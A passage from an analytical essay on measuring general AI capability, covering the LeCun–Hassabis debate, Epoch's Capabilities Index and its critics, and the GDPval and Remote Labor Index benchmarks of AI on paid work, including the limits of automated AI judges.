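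Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but argued that a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone airliners.

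Hassabis's concession rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. For example, of the 16 possible sequences of four binary digits, two begin 0, 0, 0. One of these ends in 0 and the other in 1, so predicting that the pattern will continue is right once and wrong once, as is predicting that it will break. The same is true of every other three-digit beginning, so no method of predicting the last digit is right more than half the time.

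However, the theorem only rules out a best learner if every problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter's formula gives more weight to simple environments, so an agent that looks for simple patterns can do better than one that doesn't. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify this weighting. If that criticism is right, no neutral choice of weights exists, and a claim that a system is general always depends on which problems somebody chose to count.

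LeCun is therefore right that human intelligence is not universal, and he later said that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. Hassabis's reply is weaker on learning efficiency. A system that could learn bookkeeping from ten million ledgers would be general in his sense, but few firms have that many ledgers. Neither argument prevents us from asking whether a machine could replace a person, because that question concerns the problems people are paid to solve. Nearly all the visual rules in LeCun's calculation are random lists of yes-or-no answers with no pattern to learn, and no job requires knowing them.

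## The Epoch Capabilities Index: general capability as one number

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about whether any mind is general, but people who compare AI models usually talk as if general capability were a single quantity that increases with each new model. If it were, an employer could learn a lot from one number about whether a system was ready for a job. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks.

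### Comparing models that took different tests

A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath. Neither test can rank all four models. Models released years apart also often have no test in common.

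Epoch borrowed its solution from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model *m* has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, in which models have five attempts to write working code for unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has one of 0.21. A model therefore needs to gain about 35 capability points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

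Suppose model A has only taken WeirdML and scored 60%, while model B has only taken ARC-AGI and scored 65%. Rearranging the formula gives each model's capability from its score, *s*:

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b} \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For model A this is 145.4 + 0.405/0.08, or 150.5. For model B it is 145.4 + 0.619/0.21, or 148.3. Model A is therefore more capable, despite its lower score. The formula also predicts how they would do on each other's tests. Model A should get 74% on ARC-AGI, and model B should get 56% on WeirdML.

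The comparison depends on other models that were tested on both benchmarks. If models that score about 50% on WeirdML also score about 50% on ARC-AGI, the two tests are equally difficult. If slightly better models score a little higher on WeirdML and much higher on ARC-AGI, then ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. In practice a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and two tests can be linked through a chain of other tests. The links are fairly thin, since Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so models A and B would not qualify.

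### The latest values

The formula uses only the differences between capability and difficulty, so Epoch has to choose where the scale starts and how big a point is. It does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The values below are from data that Epoch AI accessed on September 1, 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
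| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The intervals for the top three overlap almost completely, so the index cannot show which of them is best. The data predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's trend line, extended to early December 2026, gives about 169 for the next leading model, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175.

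The index has no human baseline, and adding one would be hard because a person's score would depend heavily on the benchmark used. The formula would give the two people who scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1 an ECI of about 162 and 164, level with Claude Fable 5. But unless they were research mathematicians, they would score close to zero on FrontierMath, which would give them an ECI far below the model's. An ECI of 162 therefore ranks a model against other models, and doesn't mean that it can do what any particular person can do.

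### How much one number explains

Ho and colleagues admit that no single number can fully capture what a model can do, but they used one to see how well the simplest method would work, and it worked fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, models' ECIs accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, on average, although Ho and colleagues had used these same scores to fit the curves. If the benchmarks measured unrelated skills, the ECI would account for little of this variation.

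Benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Krakauer reports that the common factor *g* typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores. The figures for language models are mostly higher. Krakauer gives 66% for the 591 models that Ilić and Gignac studied. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five.

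The higher percentages don't show that AI is more unified than human intelligence. Krakauer's five benchmarks covered mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, a narrow range compared with a human test battery. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, analyzed a much wider collection that included video, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio. There, the largest component explained only about half the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* makes the related objection that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people. According to the blog, the conflicting results for language models, with three factors in one study and one in another, suggest that AI researchers don't have such a set yet.

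Burnham then removed general capability and looked at the next component, which was high for tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as office work and using a desktop computer, and low for vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the lowest was GPT-5, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant, but Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

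### One ability or shared training

Burnham describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers fund work on all of them.

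Release dates alone can produce a strong correlation between benchmarks. In a made-up example, four models come out in each of three years. Average scores in both mathematics and vision are 20% in the first year, 40% in the second and 60% in the third. Within each year, one model scores ten points above average in both subjects, one scores ten below in both, one scores ten above in mathematics and ten below in vision, and one does the reverse. Within a year, mathematics scores therefore don't predict vision scores. Yet the rank correlation across all 12 models is 0.74, almost the same as the median Epoch found for real benchmarks. Epoch warns that tests covering models from many years will show higher correlations for this reason.

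Krakauer lists other causes: developers train their models on overlapping internet text and work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters also had higher general scores, though the gains shrank as models grew. They asked whether the common factor was intelligence or only achievement, as when a student who has studied more does better in every exam.

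The best evidence for the deep world is that early language models, trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, beat specialized programs at many language tasks. Burnham thinks Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is somewhat stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy such data if skills transferred freely.

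Burnham suggests trying models on an unusual test that they cannot have seen in training and checking whether their scores follow general capability. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on it with the standard harness, despite an ECI of 161. This shows that a model with a high ECI can score very low on a new kind of task. It doesn't settle the question, because the harness accounts for some of the low score and GPT-6 Astra did far better two months later.

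An employer would benefit from knowing whether we are in the deep world or the contingent one. In the deep world, progress in mathematics is a sign that AI will soon be better at bookkeeping too, whereas in the contingent world, somebody has to decide that bookkeeping is worth the cost of training AI to do it. The index would rise in both worlds, so an employer can't use it to tell them apart.

### Whether a point has a fixed size

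*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that even if models do differ along a single dimension, nobody has a unit for measuring it. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Someone who gets six questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.

Ratios between ECI values are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. When Ho and colleagues first published their method, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, which made GPT-5 look 66% more capable. On the current scale, the difference is 19%. The percentage changed only because the zero point did, so a claim that AI has become "twice as capable" has no meaning on this index. Epoch AI also calls the absolute values meaningless.

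Epoch and Lewis disagree about what differences between scores mean. Epoch holds that the scale is linear, so a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the sizes of these steps come from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. With a logistic curve, the two steps are equal, so progress is steady. With a straight line, the steps are 23 and 15 points, so progress is slowing down. With a curve that has longer tails, the second step would be larger than the first, so progress would be speeding up. The benchmark data give little basis for choosing between these curves. Lewis cites the original paper's comparison, in which a logistic curve explained 86% of the variation and a straight line with cut-off ends explained 87%.

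On any one benchmark, gaining ten points on the index multiplies a model's odds of success (the ratio of its expected score to the points it is expected to miss) by the same factor, wherever the model starts. That factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML, because their slopes differ. If every benchmark had the same slope, the index would have a consistent unit. Lewis points out that this unit would still measure success at answering benchmark questions, which may have no simple relationship to being good at the work.

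Equal gains on the index don't match people's impressions of equal progress either. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by perhaps twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, but many people found the later improvement less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, the sparse data on early models and the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Lewis thinks the method never justified comparing the sizes of the two improvements.

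### Testing the claim that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete). Two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier kinds, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. On the September data, the best score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

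Lewis offers another explanation, that the tests may have shifted toward the new models' strengths. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. On average, their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Such a shift could bend the index upward even if the models' other abilities improved at the old rate.

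The choice of benchmarks affects what counts as general. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate index for cybersecurity, because the main index included almost none in that field. A large improvement in hacking alone would therefore barely raise a model's score on the main index, while an improvement in mathematics alone would raise it noticeably. Epoch's separate indexes for mathematics and software can't show whether AI has improved faster in those fields than in others, because the method scales all the indexes to rise at the same overall pace.

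WeirdML, Epoch's fourth measure, showed no acceleration. This fits Lewis's explanation, since WeirdML is a single test and its mix of tasks didn't shift toward reasoning. It also fits Epoch's view that WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, differs from the conditions developers have trained models for. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain, since an earlier Epoch analysis placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

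Lewis concedes that the evidence about slopes is far from conclusive and would also fit a real acceleration. But part of Epoch's finding doesn't depend on how much capability a point represents. OpenAI released o1 two months before GPT-4.5, and o1 scored clearly higher (142.7 against 137.6). This comparison only requires the index to rank the models correctly, as does the observation that the Chinese company Z.ai matched GPT-5's level with GLM-5.1 about eight months after GPT-5 came out. Such comparisons are enough to show that reasoning models were a major advance, but not that general capability began to grow two or three times as fast.

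The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Much office work is of that kind, so even a real acceleration in the index would be weak evidence that AI's ability to replace office workers was improving faster.

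### Rating tasks by what they demand

Lewis recommends replacing questions about AI in general with specific ones wherever possible. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, offer a way to do this across many kinds of task. They use 18 sets of written criteria to rate what each task demands, then describe a model by the levels of demand it can handle. *Scales++* (2025), which applies the system, lists 16 of the dimensions these criteria cover, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other people's minds, and five kinds of knowledge. A language model, GPT-4o, rates each task from 0 to 5 on every dimension.

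In the invented example below, the first two rows show the levels two models can usually handle, and the other rows show the levels two tasks require.

| | Quantitative reasoning | Identifying relevant information | Understanding other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Reconciling a ledger | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Answering an angry client | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Both models have the same average, but model A would be expected to handle the ledger and fail with the client, and model B to do the opposite. A single capability score would hide this difference. The profile also helps explain failures, since it shows which requirement was too high for the model.

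On Epoch's index, a benchmark's difficulty depends on how the tested models performed, and a model's value can shift slightly when Epoch adds results for others. Zhou and colleagues rate a task's demands from the task itself, so their levels don't depend on any particular group of test-takers. They train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from these ratings whether a model will succeed. They report that it predicts well even for tasks and benchmarks it has not seen. This largely avoids Lewis's objection, because the predictions can be checked against actual results without assuming that the step from level 2 to level 3 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

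This is closer to what an employer needs than a single number. A firm could rate a sample of its own tasks and estimate which ones a model would get right before trying it. But the ratings depend on how well a language model makes them, and it can only rate tasks that have been written down. The 16 dimensions in *Scales++* also don't include remembering from one week to the next, so a profile wouldn't show the memory problem that could keep a model from replacing a bookkeeper.

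## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: AI on paid work

Two benchmarks from the fall of 2025 give models real work and compare the results with a professional's, which is a more direct test of whether a model can do a task than rating what the task demands. OpenAI's GDPval uses office tasks from 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses whole projects of the kind clients commission from freelancers. Both report how often the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, but GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the RLI.

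### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. This counts work by wages, one of the readings that OpenAI's charter definition of AGI allows. They had GPT-4o label every task listed for each occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with frequent and important tasks given more weight.

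People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, but GDPval tests only part of the work they are paid for. Up to 40% of an occupation's work can happen away from a computer, and GDPval has no tasks from that part. A nursing professional among the experts praised the tasks for requiring clinical accuracy and professional formatting. Nurses need both, but they also have to lift patients and give injections, which GDPval doesn't test.

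The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each expert turned a piece of real work into a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and supplied a finished product. At least three reviewers then checked every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from a subset of 220, five for each occupation. Half of the tasks in this subset would take a professional five hours or less, and the median task is worth about $175 at typical US wages.

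Other experts from the same occupation graded the results by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts judged each attempt, so each score is based on nine judgments per task. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from AI. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

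### What 47.6% meant

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the first round. Experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. It did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. OpenAI's models had improved quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39% for GPT-5.

Human parity on GDPval is a little above 50%, not 100%, because graders comparing two equally skilled professionals on the same tasks would rate the second one's work as better or tied slightly more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 was close to parity. Agreement between graders was only 71%, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other doesn't.

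Much of the work that lost its comparison was still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts review the work on which GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version. Nearly half was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of all its work was unfit for use, including about 2% that would have been catastrophic. An office might tolerate the unfit work if someone caught it in time, but it would be unlikely to keep an accountant who made a catastrophic mistake on one task in fifty.

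These scores are from 2025 models, and current ones would almost certainly do much better. However, newer figures under the GDPval name don't always measure the same thing. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA and reports the results as Elo ratings, which depend on how often a model beats the others. These ratings are good for ranking models, but they don't give the share of tasks on which a model equals a professional, so they can't be compared directly with the 47.6%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Claude Opus 5.5 was still ahead of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA in November. A buyer could use that result to decide which of the two to try first, but it doesn't show whether either could do the work without the buyer's staff.

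### Whether trying the model saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what an office would gain from using a model this good. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes for a task in the published set. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, which works out at about four and a half minutes. But someone has to read the result and decide whether it is good enough, and that took an expert 109 minutes. If it isn't good enough, the expert does the task from scratch. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for the review, *H* for the human's time and *w* for the model's win rate, the expected time is

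$$M + R + (1 - w)\,H$$

For GPT-5 this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so using the model saves the office 11% of its time, even though the model was 90 times faster.

Most of the remaining time goes to the human redoing failed work, so the win rate matters far more than the model's speed. With these review times, a model has to win about 28% of the time before trying it saves any time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so it would have slowed the office down. The calculation understates the model's benefit by assuming that the expert redoes every losing task, since nearly half of GPT-5's losing work was acceptable. It also overstates the benefit by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

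This calculation is about AI assisting a professional, who in every version still spends almost two hours per task on review. To replace the professional, a firm would have to accept the AI's output without that review.

### When the context comes with the task

A GDPval request contains everything the model needs to know. It may specify where to find a figure in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders judged 89% of the requests to be about as clear as real ones, so the tasks are not unusually detailed for written assignments. But in most jobs, written assignments are only part of the work. A manager may ask an accountant why margins fell in March, and the accountant has to find out which file is current, whether refunds count, and who will read the answer.

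To see how much this mattered, Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote the requests to leave out such guidance, which cut them to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the main results. It also tested a model from 2025, and developers have been trying hard to make agents better at working out what an unclear request means.

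Still, the experiment identifies a part of the job that GDPval's main score doesn't test, because a person has already done it by writing a complete request. GDPval also excludes tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, private personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. A bookkeeper uses unwritten knowledge, for example, when remembering that one client always pays in two installments.

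### 240 freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought completed projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, instead of starting from a list of occupations and asking for typical tasks. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and paid them about $41 per project. They collected 550 projects, discarded more than half, and added some from other sources, which left them with 240.

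Each project consists of a brief describing the work, the files the freelancer started from, and what the freelancer delivered. The freelancers also reported their hours and prices.

| | GDPval (220 graded tasks) | Remote Labor Index (240 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Mean human time | 9.5 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Mean value | $398 | $633 |
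| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, floor plans, audio |
| Who judges | Experts in the occupation, blind | Three trained evaluators, who know which is the AI's |

RLI projects take longer than GDPval tasks but pay less per hour. Mean price divided by mean time is about $22 an hour for RLI, compared with more than $40 for GDPval. The gap in AI's results on the two tests therefore has little to do with AI being ready for low-paid work but not for high-paid work.

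It has much more to do with the kind of work. A language model's native output is text, and many GDPval tasks end in a document. The RLI includes animation, architecture, product design, music and games, where the agent has to operate graphical software and then judge by eye or ear whether the result is good. Mazeika and colleagues also left out most writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have provided little information. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the score. An automation rate of 10% on the RLI doesn't mean that AI can do 10% of freelance work, because the easiest part for AI is missing. The RLI also excludes tutoring, customer service, project management and other work that needs contact with clients or a team. Its projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

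Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators are told to allow the AI's work the same minor flaws as the freelancer's. A project passes if at least two of three evaluators accept the AI's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

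The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but agreement was much easier to achieve here because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The audits are more convincing. The researchers rechecked every success, and a separate check of 50 randomly chosen projects found no good work that evaluators had rejected.

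When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of the total $143,991. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupt or empty files, or an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and web charts, where a model can finish the job by writing code or calling an image generator.

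### A ring with a different stone

One of the projects begins with a photograph and a table of specifications for an engagement ring with a rectangular emerald-cut stone. The client wants the stone changed to a marquise cut, which is long and narrow with a point at each end, and asks for an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

An agent has to build a 3D model of the ring from the photograph, keep everything the client wants kept, and redesign the setting for a stone of a different shape. The new setting has to hold the stone, and the pictures have to show the same ring as the 3D model.

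Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) shows three models' attempts at a marquise ring. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than anything earlier models had made. However, its prongs, the small metal claws that grip the stone, were simple and rounded, which the Center considered low-effort and unprofessional. A jeweler would notice this immediately, but a customer who had never bought a marquise ring might not.

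In another project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new bathroom design. GPT-5.5 returned an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen, untextured block. The client would have approved the picture and then found nothing to build from.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

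The automation rate rose slowly at first and then very fast. The project counts below follow from the percentages.

| Published | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
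| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Some reports give Fable 5's July score as 16.1%, which matches 35 successes out of 218 projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls interrupted the evaluation after only 218 of the 240 projects had results. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The later score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently passed three of those 22.

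The sixfold rise from 2.5% to 15.8% by July reflects both better models and a better setup. In the first round, agents could spend at most $30 on a project, and those that ran in Scale AI's desktop environment had a default limit of one hour. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when the work needed one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also raised the spending limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word processed. These changes were reasonable, because an employer would want to know what a model can do with a good setup.

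The November figures are from the comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, which accompanied the model's release on November 9. Fable 5.2 ran at its "high" effort setting, which is not its highest, and the Claude models ran with their usual safeguards on. The table omits the harness, the budget and who graded the projects, and the July results show that all three can matter. Two details suggest the test was much the same as before. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which would be unlikely if the run had used a smaller sample. And Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, just above its predecessor's 15.8% in July. If a more lenient grader had replaced the human evaluators, Fable 5.1's score would probably have jumped too.

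The safest comparison is between models in the table, where Fable 5.2 more than doubled the score of the previous version. Mowshowitz singles out this result as a large gain and as proof that the model can handle work that was previously impossible. Sampling error doesn't explain the gain. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5.2's true rate would probably lie between 35% and 48%, well above the others. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, however, are only one project apart. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, publishes no margins of error, so readers can easily take such small differences too seriously.

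### Why an AI judge accepted too much

Human grading is slow and expensive, and becomes more so as the work improves and its faults get harder to find. In July the Center for AI Safety reported an attempt to automate it with an AI agent. The agent opened the human and AI versions of each project in real applications, inspected them and judged whether a client would accept the AI version. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as human evaluators had. They then used it to grade two newer models.

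| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, the judge accepted 43 projects and the humans accepted 15. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15 that the humans accepted, the other 28, about two in three, were unacceptable. A company that used this judge to decide what to send to customers would mostly send them bad work.

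The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom, the judge has to open the 3D file, turn the model around and notice that it is a block, and agents are worst at operating such software. The adjustment on older models couldn't reveal this weakness because much of their work had obvious failures. For example, a judge doesn't need a video editor to tell that an eight-second video is too short. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, so a larger share of their failures are the kind that an automated judge misses.

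Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. But the grader was built on GPT-5, and it agreed with humans less often when it graded work by capable OpenAI models. Other research has found that models tend to rate their own work more highly.

Such judges are still useful for comparing models. The RLI judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, which is enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. But the judge's percentage is not a reliable measure of the share of work that AI can do. An error by a factor of two or three would turn 15% into 40%, a difference about as large as the real improvement between July and November.

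### A critic that helps

The same July update recommends using one AI to check another. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the researchers added a second agent that reviews each project as a demanding client would. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief. The first agent then revises the work, and the two repeat this until the second agent approves it or the budget runs out. The Center reports that this improved the results and made extra spending more worthwhile, but doesn't say by how much.

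The critic can miss the same faults as the judge and still be useful, because its job is easier. Finding three faults out of ten is enough for a critic to improve the work, but it doesn't help a judge if the other seven would have made the client send the work back. The loop could even make automated judging harder, since it removes the faults an AI can detect and leaves the rest.

GDPval gives a smaller example of the same effect. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, a check a person would have made without being told. Serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the stray black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared. Its win rate rose by about five percentage points.

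### Long projects were not harder

Results on GDPval and the RLI differ in how AI performance changes with task length. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can finish, depends on longer tasks being harder for AI, and the RLI results don't fit that assumption.

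The reason seems to be that the RLI mixes very different kinds of work, so the type of work matters more than its length. A skilled musician can transcribe a short recording quickly, and a person can play a new game for half an hour and report what is wrong with it, but the models could do neither. An illustration or a piece of code might take a person a whole day, while a model finishes it in minutes. Within programming alone, longer tasks are probably harder for models.

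The finding is tentative because there were few successes to analyze. Fable 5 had 38. Dividing the projects into five equal groups would put about eight successes in each, and two or three more or fewer in one group would change the slope. The freelancers also estimated their own hours, and about one project in six has no time recorded. But the data rule out a steep decline like the one in programming, where models succeed at nearly all short tasks and almost no long ones.

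For an employer, therefore, a job's length is a poor guide to whether AI can take it over. A design studio can't assume that AI will take over its two-hour jobs before its longer ones.

### From finished work to a replaced freelancer

A high GDPval score shows that a model can do parts of a job when someone else has defined them. This is good evidence that fewer people could do the same amount of office work, but weak evidence that a model could hold any of the 44 jobs, because the test doesn't include finding out what needs doing. Mazeika and colleagues similarly take GDPval to show that AI could help people in many professions, and they designed the RLI to test whether it could finish whole projects by itself.

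The RLI comes closer to measuring substitution. A client who orders a logo needs only the finished logo, so if the AI's version is as good as the freelancer's, the freelancer loses the sale. With Fable 5.2, this would be true of about four in ten of the projects, up from one in forty a year earlier.

Before starting a project, a freelancer has to find the client, agree on a price and learn what the client has in mind. The RLI starts after these steps. Its agents received a finished brief and the instruction "Do not ask any questions." The brief made the work easier, because the researchers had checked that it was complete and the agent never had to discover that the client had forgotten to mention something important. The ban on questions made the work harder. A freelancer who wasn't sure about the prongs could have sent a sketch and asked, while the agent had to guess. Freelancers also usually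 get a chance to revise, and some of the work that evaluators rejected might have been fine after one more round of comments from the client.

The client also has to recognize good work. An RLI evaluation in the first round took about 11 minutes, but the evaluators could compare the work with a professional's version of the same project. Real clients have no such version, and they often hire a freelancer because they don't know what a good floor plan looks like.

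Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200, the median price, but tries an AI first for $50. If the AI succeeds 41.3% of the time, the expected cost is $50 plus 58.7% of $200, or $167. The client saves $33 on average, but has to inspect every result and wait longer when the AI fails. If the AI attempt costs $150, the expected cost is $267, and the client would do better to hire the freelancer directly. On a project at the mean price of $633, even a $150 attempt would save over $100 on average. The RLI's own measure of savings, "autoflation", counts only the cheapest successful attempt at each project and leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out that they failed.

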